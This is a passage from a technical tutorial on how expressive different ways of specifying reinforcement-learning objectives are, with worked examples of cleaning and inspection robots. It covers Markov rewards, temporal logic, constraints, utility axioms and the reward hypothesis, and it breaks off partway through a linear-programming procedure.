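# Choosing a language for objectives in reinforcement learning: what rewards, reward machines, temporal logic, constraints and multiple objectives can express

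## Environments, policies and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. The designer usually defines what counts as acting well with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a single step. The system then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. A designer can instead write a small automaton that switches between reward functions as events unfold, a formula of temporal logic, a reward function with limits on certain undesirable outcomes, or several reward functions with a rule for trading them off.

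Rewards, reward machines, temporal logic, constraints and multiple objectives are all formal languages for objectives, and they differ in what they can express. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that every goal and purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined a precise version of that claim in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and found tasks that no ordinary reward function captures. Whether a particular task is among them depends on how we define "task" and "captures".

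### Environments, trajectories and policies

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a starting distribution (how likely each state is to be the first). An environment together with a reward function and a discount factor is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

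A simple example of an environment is a cleaning robot with two states, Hall and Dock, that starts in the Hall. In either state it can *stay* or *go*, and going always takes it to the other state. This description deliberately leaves out the objective, so nothing in it makes the Dock a good place to be. Abel and colleagues also leave the objective out of the model, as do Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. This makes it possible to hold the environment fixed and change the language in which the designer states what the robot is for.

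A trajectory is one infinite sequence of states and actions, such as Hall, go, Dock, stay, Dock, stay and so on for ever. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. The robot has four stationary policies that involve no chance, since it has two actions in each of two states:

- *Park*: go from the Hall, then stay in the Dock.
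- *Shuttle*: go every time.
- *Loiter*: stay wherever it is, which means staying in the Hall.
- A fourth policy that stays in the Hall but would leave the Dock. It never reaches the Dock, so it behaves exactly like Loiter.

A policy can also randomise. For example, the policy *Hesitate* tosses a fair coin at every step in the Hall to decide whether to go, and stays in the Dock once there. A history-dependent policy can depend on the past as well as the current state. "Leave the Dock after ten steps of charging" is history-dependent because the current state alone does not record how many steps the robot has charged.

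### Return, and why it is linear

A Markov reward gives a number R(s, a, s′) for each transition, that is, for each triple of state, action and next state. The number depends on that transition alone. To add up an infinite sequence of rewards without getting infinity, one multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The discounted sum along one trajectory ξ is its return:

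G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by this number.

Suppose the designer sets the reward to 1 for each step the robot stays in the Dock, −2 for each move and 0 for each step it stays in the Hall. With γ = 0.9, Park has a return of −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = −2 + 9 = 7. Loiter has a return of 0. Shuttle receives −2 at every step forever, so its return is −20.

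A more useful way to get the same numbers is to use the policy's occupancy measure, a list with one entry for each transition. Each entry is the expected number of times the policy makes that transition, with a visit at step t counted as γᵗ. The entry for (s, a, s′) is the sum over t of γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′). For the robot, the entries are as follows.

| Policy | Hall, stay | Hall, go | Dock, stay | Dock, go |
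|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Hesitate | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). A policy's expected return is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. Park gives 1 × (−2) + 9 × 1 = 7, as before, and Hesitate gives 0.91 × (−2) + 8.18 × 1 = 6.36. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write this as a product of two vectors, J(π) = R · m(π), where m(π) is the occupancy measure. Expected return is therefore linear in m(π). The policy and the environment determine m(π), and the designer chooses only the weights in R.

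Linearity has teeth. Hesitate's row is a mixture of two others, one eleventh Loiter and ten elevenths Park. Its expected return must therefore be the same mixture of theirs, whatever numbers the designer picks, and so it always lands somewhere between them. A designer who happened to want Hesitate ranked strictly above both Park and Loiter could tune rewards for ever without getting it. (A different discount factor changes the proportions of the mixture but not the conclusion.)

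The occupancy measure also loses information, but only when policies can depend on history. Let *Gamble* be the policy that makes one random choice at the first step. With probability 1/11 the robot stays in the Hall forever, and otherwise it goes straight to the Dock and stays there. Gamble is history-dependent because a robot still in the Hall at the second step has to act on the outcome of that choice. Its occupancy measure at γ = 0.9 is identical to Hesitate's, so every Markov reward with that discount factor gives the two policies the same expected return. Yet Hesitate eventually reaches the Dock with probability 1, while Gamble has a 1/11 chance of never reaching it, which matters if the robot needs to be charged.

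Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary policies share an occupancy measure only if they also share the whole probability distribution over trajectories. They compare languages over stationary policies only, on the grounds that common algorithms such as Q-learning produce no other kind. Their proofs that a language cannot produce some ordering still hold when history-dependent policies are included, but some of their positive results do not. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) avoids part of the problem by defining preferences over distributions of trajectories instead of over policies, since a history-dependent policy can generate distributions that no stationary policy can.

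### Three standards for expressing a task

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward in the robot example doesn't change how any two policies compare. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the syntax of a language. The numbers are symbols, and their meaning lies in the preferences over behaviour that they represent. On this view, an objective expresses a task when the preferences it produces match the ones the designer intended. The literature uses at least three standards for a match.

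The most lenient standard requires only that the wanted policy be optimal, and almost any policy can meet it. For any deterministic stationary policy, set the reward to 0 for the action the policy would choose in each state and to −1 for every other action. No policy can earn more than 0, and the wanted policy earns exactly 0, so it is optimal. Skalse and Abate, who give this construction, call the problem "rather trivial" when posed this way. There are a few exceptions. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, and no reward separates two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. A more serious problem is that the designer must already know the right action in every state to write this reward, which leaves little to learn.

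This construction also doesn't rank the other policies sensibly. If Park is the wanted policy for the robot, Park earns 0, Shuttle earns −4.74 and Loiter earns −10. The earlier reward, which penalized moves, also made Park optimal, but it ranked Loiter second and Shuttle a distant last. Abel and colleagues make the same point with a textbook grid world that contains a goal and a fire. The task "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands harmlessly at the start.

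A stricter standard, from Abel and colleagues, starts from a set of acceptable policies and requires the objective to separate them from the rest. Under *equal* acceptance, all the acceptable policies must tie for best. Under *range* acceptance, they may differ in value as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy. In one of their examples, only range acceptance is possible. There are two states and two actions, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states. If the other three policies tie for best, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the unacceptable policy ties with them. No reward can therefore achieve equal acceptance. A slightly lower reward for the second action in both states achieves range acceptance, because it makes the unacceptable policy worse than the other three.

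The strictest of the three standards requires a language to express the whole policy ordering, a ranking of all policies in which any two can be compared and ties are possible. Skalse and Abate adopt this standard, as do Subramani and colleagues, mainly because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complicated environment. Which imperfect policy a robotics team ends up with depends on how the objective ranks the imperfect policies against each other. If training on the robot's task stalls before it finds Park, the 0-and-−1 reward pushes it towards Shuttle, but a designer who pays for worn-out motors would much rather have Loiter. Subramani and colleagues add that an ordering is the most fine-grained standard they know of, so it reveals every difference between languages that the acceptable-set standard does, and more.

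A fair reply is that a complete ordering requires more than most people want to specify. Even two states and two actions allow infinitely many randomised policies, and nobody has a view on every pair. The designer cannot use a tie to express having no view, because a tie requires the two policies to score exactly the same. In the equal-acceptance example, the task failed only because it required such ties. Abel and colleagues allow for this by also studying partial orderings, in which the designer ranks some excellent, some good and some terrible policies and leaves the rest unranked.

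I think the reply is right about tasks, but it weakens the theory less than it first appears to, because it applies in only one direction.

If a language can express exactly the wanted ordering of policies, it also ranks the right policy first and the acceptable policies above the unacceptable ones, so a positive result also covers users who need only one of these. A negative result is weaker, because it may depend on a pair of policies that nobody would ever compare. A designer who meets one should therefore check whether range acceptance would be enough. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this check in a single finite environment.

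### Comparing one language with another

With orderings as the standard, comparing languages becomes a matter of comparing sets. Fix an environment E and a language X, and collect every policy ordering that some objective written in X produces in E. Call that set Ord(X, E). Subramani and colleagues define X to be at least as expressive as Y when

Ord(X, E) ⊇ Ord(Y, E) for every finite environment E.

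This means that, in every environment, X yields every ordering that Y yields. A single environment where Y yields an ordering that X does not refutes this. Two languages are incomparable when each can express an ordering in some environment that the other cannot.

Markov rewards and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each express an ordering of policies that the other cannot. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, and it ranks policies by the probability that their trajectories make it true. Park, Loiter and Shuttle each produce exactly one trajectory, so any formula scores each of them 0 or 1 and cannot rank all three in strict order. The reward that penalized moves can rank them this way. For an ordering that LTL can express and Markov rewards cannot, take the formula "eventually the robot is in the Dock" and the policies that leave the Hall with probability p at each step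 and then stay in the Dock. Every policy with p above zero satisfies the formula with probability 1, while the policy with p = 0 never satisfies it. Expected discounted return changes continuously with p, so no Markov reward can give every positive p the same return and p = 0 a lower one.

The definition lets the designer choose a new objective for each environment, which makes it easier for a task to count as expressible. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them. This can be a problem for anyone who trains a robot in a simulator and then moves it to a real building.

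"Expressive" also has an older sense in automata theory, which concerns the sequences a language can pick out. In that sense, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL, because they match regular expressions and cannot state conditions on an infinite sequence. But Subramani and colleagues, who define expressivity by the policy orderings a language can produce, compared every pair of seventeen languages and found that reward machines and LTL are incomparable.

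The main families appear below, each with the formula it uses to rank policies. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over the policy's trajectories, and J₁, J₂ and so on are the expected returns of separate reward functions.

| Family | What the designer writes | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each transition | J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] |
| Limit-average reward | The same, judged by the long-run average per step | J(π) = lim (1/N) · E[r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁], with n = N → ∞ |
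| Reward machine | A finite automaton that reads the trajectory and decides which reward function Rₜ applies now | J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] |
| Linear temporal logic | A formula φ built with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" | J(π) = P(φ is true of ξ) |
| Constrained objective | One reward to maximise and a threshold c for another | Maximise J₂(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ c |
| Multi-objective, outer function | Several rewards and a function f of their averages | J(π) = f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)) |
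| Lexicographic objective | Several rewards in order of priority | Compare J₁ first, and J₂ only if J₁ ties |
| Inner function | A reward and a function f of each trajectory's return | J(π) = E[f(G(ξ))] |
| Regularised objective | A reward and a penalty F, with weight α, on the policy's action probabilities | J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − α F[π(sₜ)])] |

Two of the rows need explaining before they count as orderings. A constraint separates policies that meet it from those that do not, but does not say how to rank the ones that fail. Skalse and Abate rank policies below the threshold by J₁, so that coming closer to the limit is always an improvement, and place them all below the policies that meet it. A cap on a cost works the same way with the sign reversed. The lexicographic row has no single score to maximise. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition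 under which no single-number reward can represent the preferences and a two-dimensional reward is needed, with the second dimension as a tie-breaker. They also find that optimal policies under such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the ordinary case, while optimal policies under constraints do not.

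## Stating the demand before choosing a language

Choosing between these families is easier once the task is clear. A demand in plain English may concern single steps, or it may concern averages over many runs, which cannot be measured from a single run. Axioms from decision theory help separate the demands a reward can express from those it cannot.

### One robot and eight demands

One example is an inspection robot in a building with four places: a dock, site A, site B and a stairwell. At each step the robot can stay where it is or move to any other place, except that it can never leave the stairwell. Each step it spends at a site counts as one inspection, and the two sites belong to different clients. The robot's owner might want any of the following.

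1. *Reach A soon.* This depends on one transition at a time. An observer with no memory can charge the robot for every step before it arrives.
2. *Visit A, then B.* This depends on the finite past. Arriving at B counts only if the robot has already been to A, and its current position does not reveal that.
3. *Keep visiting both sites for ever.* This depends on the infinite future. A robot that has made a thousand rounds may stop tomorrow, so no finite stretch of its trajectory settles the matter.
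4. *Never enter the stairwell.* A single transition can break this demand, but only the whole infinite trajectory can fulfil it. The wording also leaves out how much the owner would give up to avoid that transition.
5. *Inspect as much as possible within an expected battery budget.* This depends on two averages over all the trajectories a policy might produce, one of inspections and one of energy. No single expensive day breaks such a budget.
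6. *Do well by the worse-served client.* This may depend on averages too: work out each client's expected inspections and look at the smaller number. But the owner might instead mean the smaller number within each trajectory, averaged afterwards. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start and serves only the winner from then on. Each client can expect half the inspections, so the policy does well on the first reading. It scores zero on the second, because one client always gets nothing.
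7. *Prefer a steady result to a gamble with a higher mean.* This depends on the spread of outcomes. The owner would rather have five inspections for certain than an even chance of none or twelve, although the gamble averages six.
8. *Always be able to return to the dock.* This depends on what the robot could have done. Picture a robot that drives to A and stays there for ever. In one building the door behind it stays open, and in another it locks. The two trajectories are identical, but only in the first building could the robot have gone back.

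The ability to return is hard to judge from a trajectory because a trajectory does not record the options the robot passed up. Pitis (2019) raises a related problem in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. To judge a trajectory that risked entering a difficult region but happened to miss it, one has to assume how the agent would have behaved there.

In the robot's own building, the designer can avoid this problem by writing "never enter the stairwell" instead of "always be able to return". The two are equivalent there because the stairwell is the only place with no way back. The substitution relies on knowing the map. In a building where the door at A locks, the robot could satisfy the same objective and still trap itself.

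### The utility axioms as tests

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences amount to maximising the average of some number. The preferences rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For the robot, an outcome is a trajectory, and each policy produces a lottery over trajectories.

Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y", X ~ Y for a tie, and pX + (1 − p)Z for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms for lotteries over finite trajectories:

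- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then some p from 0 to 1 gives pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y.
- *Independence*: X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

An owner's preferences violate completeness if she has no view on how two options compare. Suppose the building is a hospital, and she cannot say whether a route that finds more gas leaks is better than one that disturbs fewer patients. A slight improvement to one route, such as finding one more leak, can show whether she considered the routes tied. If she did, she would now prefer the improved route. If she still cannot say which is better, she had no view on the original pair.

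An owner who prefers whichever route scores higher on most criteria can violate transitivity. Suppose the first route scores 3 on inspections of A, 1 on inspections of B and 2 on battery life, the second scores 2, 3 and 1, and the third scores 1, 2 and 3. The first route beats the second on A and battery life, the second beats the third on A and B, and the third beats the first on B and battery life.

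"Never enter the stairwell" violates continuity if the owner means it absolutely. If the owner ranks a day of inspecting first, a day in the dock second and the stairwell last, continuity requires some risk of falling at which going out to inspect is as good as staying in the dock. Under an absolute ban, no such risk exists, because the dock is better at any risk above zero and inspecting is better at zero. A reward function always implies such a risk. With rewards of 10 for inspecting, 0 for the dock and −1,000,000 for the stairwell, the robot should go out whenever the risk of falling is below about one in 100,000.

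An expected battery budget breaks independence. Set the budget at 10 units, and let any plan within it beat any plan over it.

| Plan | Expected inspections | Expected battery use |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 10 | 14 |
| Short route | 4 | 8 |
| Even chance of long route or idling | 5 | 7 |
| Even chance of short route or idling | 2 | 4 |

The short route beats the long one, which is over budget. When each route is mixed half and half with idling, both mixtures fit the budget, and the one with the long route wins. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that constrained objectives break this axiom, and they find that such objectives can also break continuity. Here idling ranks below the short route and above the long one, yet no mixture of the two routes ties with idling, because any mixture within budget yields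 at least four inspections and beats idling, while any mixture over budget loses to it.

The demand about the worse-served client also violates independence if the owner looks at the smaller of two averages. Ten inspections for A alone tie with ten for B alone, because one client gets nothing either way. Mixing each option half and half with ten inspections for B alone breaks the tie, because the first option then averages five each while the second still leaves A's client with nothing.

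If preferences pass all four tests, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each trajectory, and the owner always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The proof constructs u by giving the best trajectory a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any trajectory in between is the probability p at which the owner is indifferent between getting that trajectory for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only by a shift and a positive scale factor.

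The theorem does not require u to be a sum of rewards. "Visit A, then B" passes all four tests, with a utility of 1 for trajectories that do it and 0 for the rest. A preference for steady results also passes if u is the square root of the number of inspections. Five inspections for certain then have a utility of 2.24, while an even chance of none or twelve has an expected utility of 1.73.

### From a utility to a reward for each transition

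Nobody can write down a separate number for every trajectory. One could always convert a utility into rewards by giving the robot, at each step, a reward equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the trajectory so far. As Bowling and colleagues point out, such a reward generally depends on the entire history, and computing it may require remembering all of that history. A Markov reward requires a further condition on how preferences behave over time.

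Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose one that they call memorylessness. Whatever has happened so far, the owner must rank the possible continuations just as she would with no past at all. Write t·X for transition t followed by X. Under memorylessness, u(t·X) and u(X) rank all continuations X in the same way, so they are two utilities for the same preferences. They can therefore differ only by a shift and a positive scale factor:

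u(t·X) = r(t) + γ(t) u(X)

The shift r(t) is the reward for the transition, and the scale factor γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …. This looks like the return of an ordinary reward function, except that the discount may change between transitions.

Bowling and colleagues reach the same formula from a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t and all lotteries X and Y,

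1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·X) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) Y ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·Y) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) X.

In terms of utility, this means u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) [u(X) − u(Y)]. For example, if two routes differ by 6 in utility and t is an hour's wait with γ(t) = 0.9, then adding the wait before both routes must reduce the difference to 5.4. Bowling and colleagues keep γ(t) between 0 and 1, and prove that their condition matches memorylessness if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1. If γ(t) is always 1, utility is a plain sum of rewards, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive from a stronger axiom, additivity.

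The condition also lets the designer measure the reward and the discount. The designer uses break-even gambles to find the utility of doing a transition once and of doing it twice in a row. If one inspection is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that recovers the whole reward function from comparisons, provided the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

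Pitis starts from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, instead of over trajectories. The central axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the owner to rank plans for what follows an action the same way before and after the robot takes it. The resulting discount depends on the state and action and may even exceed 1, as long as the combined discount over many steps shrinks toward zero. Earlier economists had ruled out discounts above 1 because repeating such a transition would increase utility without limit. Pitis replies that some transitions cannot be repeated, just as a chess player cannot make the same pawn move three times in a row.

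A varying discount is useful in practice. A discount of 0 when the robot reaches A makes everything afterwards irrelevant, as "reach A soon" requires. A varying discount can also express a preference for steady results. If each inspection gives a reward of 0.095 and multiplies the weight of everything later by 0.905, the total after n inspections is 1 − 0.905ⁿ, which grows ever more slowly. Five inspections for certain score 0.39, and the even chance of none or twelve scores 0.35.

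A constant discount, by contrast, is an extra assumption that none of these axioms supports. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low path with utility 100, a middle path with utility 0 or a high path with utility 50. It can jump down a level but never climb back. These utilities, together with plausible ones for four routes that switch paths, satisfy all the axioms. With a constant discount of 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes give the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other constant discount works either. Pitis also proves that there is always a reward function with a constant discount that gives the best policy and its value correctly, so only the ranking of imperfect policies can be wrong.

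Endless tasks need one more test, because no finite trajectory makes "keep visiting both sites for ever" true. Under Pitis's axiom of horizon continuity, the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another must approach the utility of never switching as n grows. If the robot makes its rounds for n steps and then stays at the dock, it has failed to keep visiting both sites for ever, so its utility is 0 however large n is. Never stopping has a utility of 1, so this task violates the axiom.

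The table lists the first condition that each demand breaks. Several of the answers depend on what the owner means.

| Demand | Reading | First condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach A soon | Nothing counts after arrival | None, if the discount may vary |
| Visit A, then B | Ranked by probability of success | Condition over time |
| Keep visiting both sites | Ranked by probability of success | Horizon continuity |
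| Never enter the stairwell | Whatever the cost | Continuity |
| Battery budget | Limit on the average | Continuity, then independence |
| Worse-served client | Smaller of two averages | Independence |
| Worse-served client | Average of the smaller count | Condition over time |
| Steady result | Square root of the inspection count | Condition over time |
| Steady result | Mean minus a penalty on variance | Independence |
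| Able to return | In any building | Not a preference over trajectories |

### Does a broken axiom count against the reward or the demand?

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the sum of one signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the hypothesis but neither confirmed nor rejected it. On their reading, it holds for Markov rewards, with discounts that may vary, exactly when preferences satisfy the four utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference. If a demand violates any of these five conditions, one can still conclude either that the reward is inadequate or that the demand is unreasonable.

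The condition over time is the hardest to defend as a standard of reasonableness, because a designer can reasonably want the robot to visit A before B. Abel and Ho suspect that the field chose its rules for adding up rewards largely because they make values easy to compute. If a demand fails only this condition, the problem is that the reward lacks memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state, and Bowling and colleagues let the reward depend on things that the designer observes but the robot does not. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and a form of dynamic consistency, but lets every comparison depend on a record of the past.

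The dispute over continuity is about whether enough benefit can justify a small risk of disaster. If every trip past the stairwell carries a one-in-a-billion risk of falling, an absolute ban on that risk keeps the robot in its dock permanently, which few owners would accept. Shakerinava and colleagues nevertheless take infinitely bad outcomes seriously as a model of critical safety requirements. They drop continuity and keep the other axioms, which leads to a lexicographic ranking. A large finite penalty better describes the preferences of an owner who would accept some tiny risk in exchange for enough inspections.

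The two sides are most evenly matched on independence. In the battery budget example, imagine that a coin toss at dawn decides whether the robot works or idles. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the long route if the robot works. Once the coin has landed on work, the long route uses 14 units against a budget of 10, and the short route looks better. Bowling and colleagues object that the right way to continue should not depend on what could have happened but didn't. They find this principle, which follows from independence, harder to reject than independence itself.

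But in a fleet, the alternatives do happen. If the owner runs a thousand such robots on one electricity bill, the idle robots' low energy use offsets the busy robots' high use, so sticking to the long route makes sense. An owner with one robot and one battery can't justify the long route this way, and she may have meant to limit each day's use. The robot's trajectory determines whether it kept to a daily limit, so a utility can reward keeping to it without breaking any of the four axioms, although the robot must then keep track of the energy it has used.

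Some violations do expose a badly written objective. For example, an objective might score a policy by its mean number of inspections minus four times the variance. A guaranteed zero inspections scores 0, while an even chance of one inspection or none scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The objective ranks certain failure above a chance of success, which no owner who wants a steady robot intends. Bowling and colleagues attribute the violation in a similar variance example to the condition over time and propose to repair it by adding to the state. But extra memory cannot reproduce the whole ranking, because variance involves the square of an average over trajectories, which cannot be computed from a single trajectory.

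The worse-served client provides a stronger argument against independence. Many people think it is fairer to toss a coin between two clients than to give everything to one of them, even though one client loses out either way. If the owner considers the two one-sided outcomes equally good, independence rules out preferring the coin toss. She could count having had a fair chance as part of the outcome, but then the outcome is no longer just a trajectory.

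What the independence axiom rules out also depends on which gambles it covers. Some training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the agent's own choices. If independence applies to every gamble, a coin toss between two plans can never be better than both, so the bonus looks irrational. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axioms only to chance in the environment and to lotteries that nature resolves before the agent starts. Under that restriction, entropy bonuses follow from the paper's axioms.

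Learning objectives from people raises a further difficulty, because Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that human choices regularly violate the utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond by distinguishing how people behave from the goals they express, but this helps less when a designer's only evidence is people's judgements. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assigns a return to each whole trajectory without assuming that the return can be broken down into rewards, which allows for preferences that the reward hypothesis excludes.

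Doubts about completeness also come from outside reinforcement learning. The philosopher Ruth Chang has examined whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared, and in 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom. Abel, who co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and Ho now treat the choice of axioms for goals as an open question. They compare it to the choice of rules in logic, where some philosophers reject even the law of excluded middle. A reward function still ranks every pair of policies, so a designer who writes one also ranks the pairs on which she has no view.

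## Testing whether an ordinary reward function is enough

A designer can check a demand against the axioms without knowing much about the environment. Once she has a particular environment, she can ask more directly whether any Markov reward ranks the policies as she wants. A computer can answer this question for small environments.

### A demand that works: reach A soon

Suppose the inspection robot receives a reward of −1 for every step that begins outside A and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that first reaches A after n steps and then stays there has a return of −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

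| Behaviour, starting in the dock | Return |
|---|---|
| Straight to A, then stay | −1 |
| To A by way of B, then stay | −1.9 |
| Back and forth between the dock and A | −5.26 |
| Never reach A | −10 |

This is nearly right, but the robot that goes back and forth reached A at the first opportunity and still ranks well below the one that lingered at B. Ending the run at A, which is equivalent to setting the discount to 0 there, fixes this.

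The discounted return also depends on how much the arrival time varies. Arriving after exactly three steps gives −2.71, while an even chance of arriving after one step or five gives −2.55, although the average wait is the same. An owner who cares about the average wait should drop the discount, which is safe as long as the robot is sure to arrive under every policy.

### Changes that leave the ordering alone

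Many other rewards give the same ordering. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the obvious change. A less obvious one is potential-based shaping, in which the designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

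Every potential except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

Designers use shaping to give a learner early hints. If the run doesn't end at A, and Φ is 5 at A and 0 elsewhere, entering A earns a bonus of 4.5, each further step there brings a penalty of 0.5, and leaving brings a penalty of 5. For a robot that goes straight to A and stays, the discounted bonus and penalties add up to 4.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.

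If a designer kept the bonus but dropped the charges, the agent would earn more by going back and forth forever (a return of 18.4) than by going straight to A and staying there (3.5). Abel and Ho illustrate the same problem with a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind getting slower. The runner's best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster.

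Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank when runs never end, because every policy gains the same total. But if the run ends at A, adding 2 to every step's reward turns the −1 into +1, so going straight to A earns only 1 while never arriving earns 10.

Skalse and Abate mention that reward can also be moved safely between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. If a lift takes the robot to A half the time and to B otherwise, a reward of 10 for landing at A is equivalent to a reward of 5 for taking the lift. This holds only while the lift keeps those odds, whereas scaling and shaping preserve the ordering in any environment, provided the discount factor stays the same.

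### The either-or task

Now suppose the robot is confined to A and B and starts at A. At each site it can take photographs or run a scan, and either action sends it to the other site. The owner wants one site photographed and the other scanned, and doesn't care which site gets which.

There are four deterministic stationary policies. Call them PP, PS, SP and SS, where the first letter is the method at A and the second the method at B. PS and SP are acceptable, and PP and SS are not. A reward that separates them must satisfy, among other things,

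J(PS) > J(PP) and J(SP) > J(SS).

PS and PP behave identically at A and visit B equally often, so the first inequality holds only if scanning pays more than photographing at B:

R(B, scan) > R(B, photograph).

SP and SS also differ only at B, but here the acceptable policy is the one that takes photographs:

R(B, photograph) > R(B, scan).

No two numbers satisfy both. The right method at B depends on the method used at A, but a Markov reward for a step at B cannot depend on what the robot did at A. The task is inexpressible under range acceptance as well as equal acceptance, because the argument does not rely on the acceptable policies having equal value. This holds for any discount factor. Abel and colleagues, from whom this example is adapted, show that the task remains inexpressible even if the designer can choose the transition probabilities.

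Their proofs also contain a test that can be done by hand. If a reward expresses an acceptable set, one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever leaving the set. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, by which such single changes can turn any policy into an optimal one without making it worse along the way. In the either-or task, any single change to PS or SP gives PP or SS, neither of which is acceptable, so the task fails the test.

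"Always move in the same direction" in a grid fails the test for the same reason. The four acceptable policies (always left, always right and so on) differ from each other in every cell. Some inexpressible sets still pass, so a pass means only that a fuller check is worthwhile.

### What the theorem covers

Abel and colleagues consider partial orderings of fixed-length trajectories as well as acceptable sets and partial orderings of policies. Trajectory orderings can describe both which goal the robot should reach and how it should get there. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

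"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for each of the three kinds of task, there is some environment and some task for which no Markov reward works. The either-or task is a counterexample in all three cases. For trajectories, the same contradiction appears if we call the two-step sequences "photograph, then scan" and "scan, then photograph" good and the other two bad.

The theorem claims only that some environments have an acceptable set that no reward can express. Abel and Ho's informal restatement is too strong, because it implies that every finite environment has one. An environment with one state and two actions has none, because a reward can favour either action or neither, and that covers every possible acceptable set.

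The either-or task is also a problem for some of the richer languages. Subramani and colleagues adapt the argument to show limits in several of the seventeen languages they compare, so a designer who meets such a task can't assume that every language richer than a plain reward can express it.

### A procedure that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues search for a reward by solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. This works because expected return is linear in the rewards.

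In an easy case, the owner wants A photographed and doesn't care what happens at B, so PP and PS are acceptable. The rewards for photographing and scanning are w and x at A, and y and z at B.

1. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Here these neighbours are SP and SS.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every neighbour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot makes 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B, so J(PP) = 5.26w + 4.74y, and similarly for the others.
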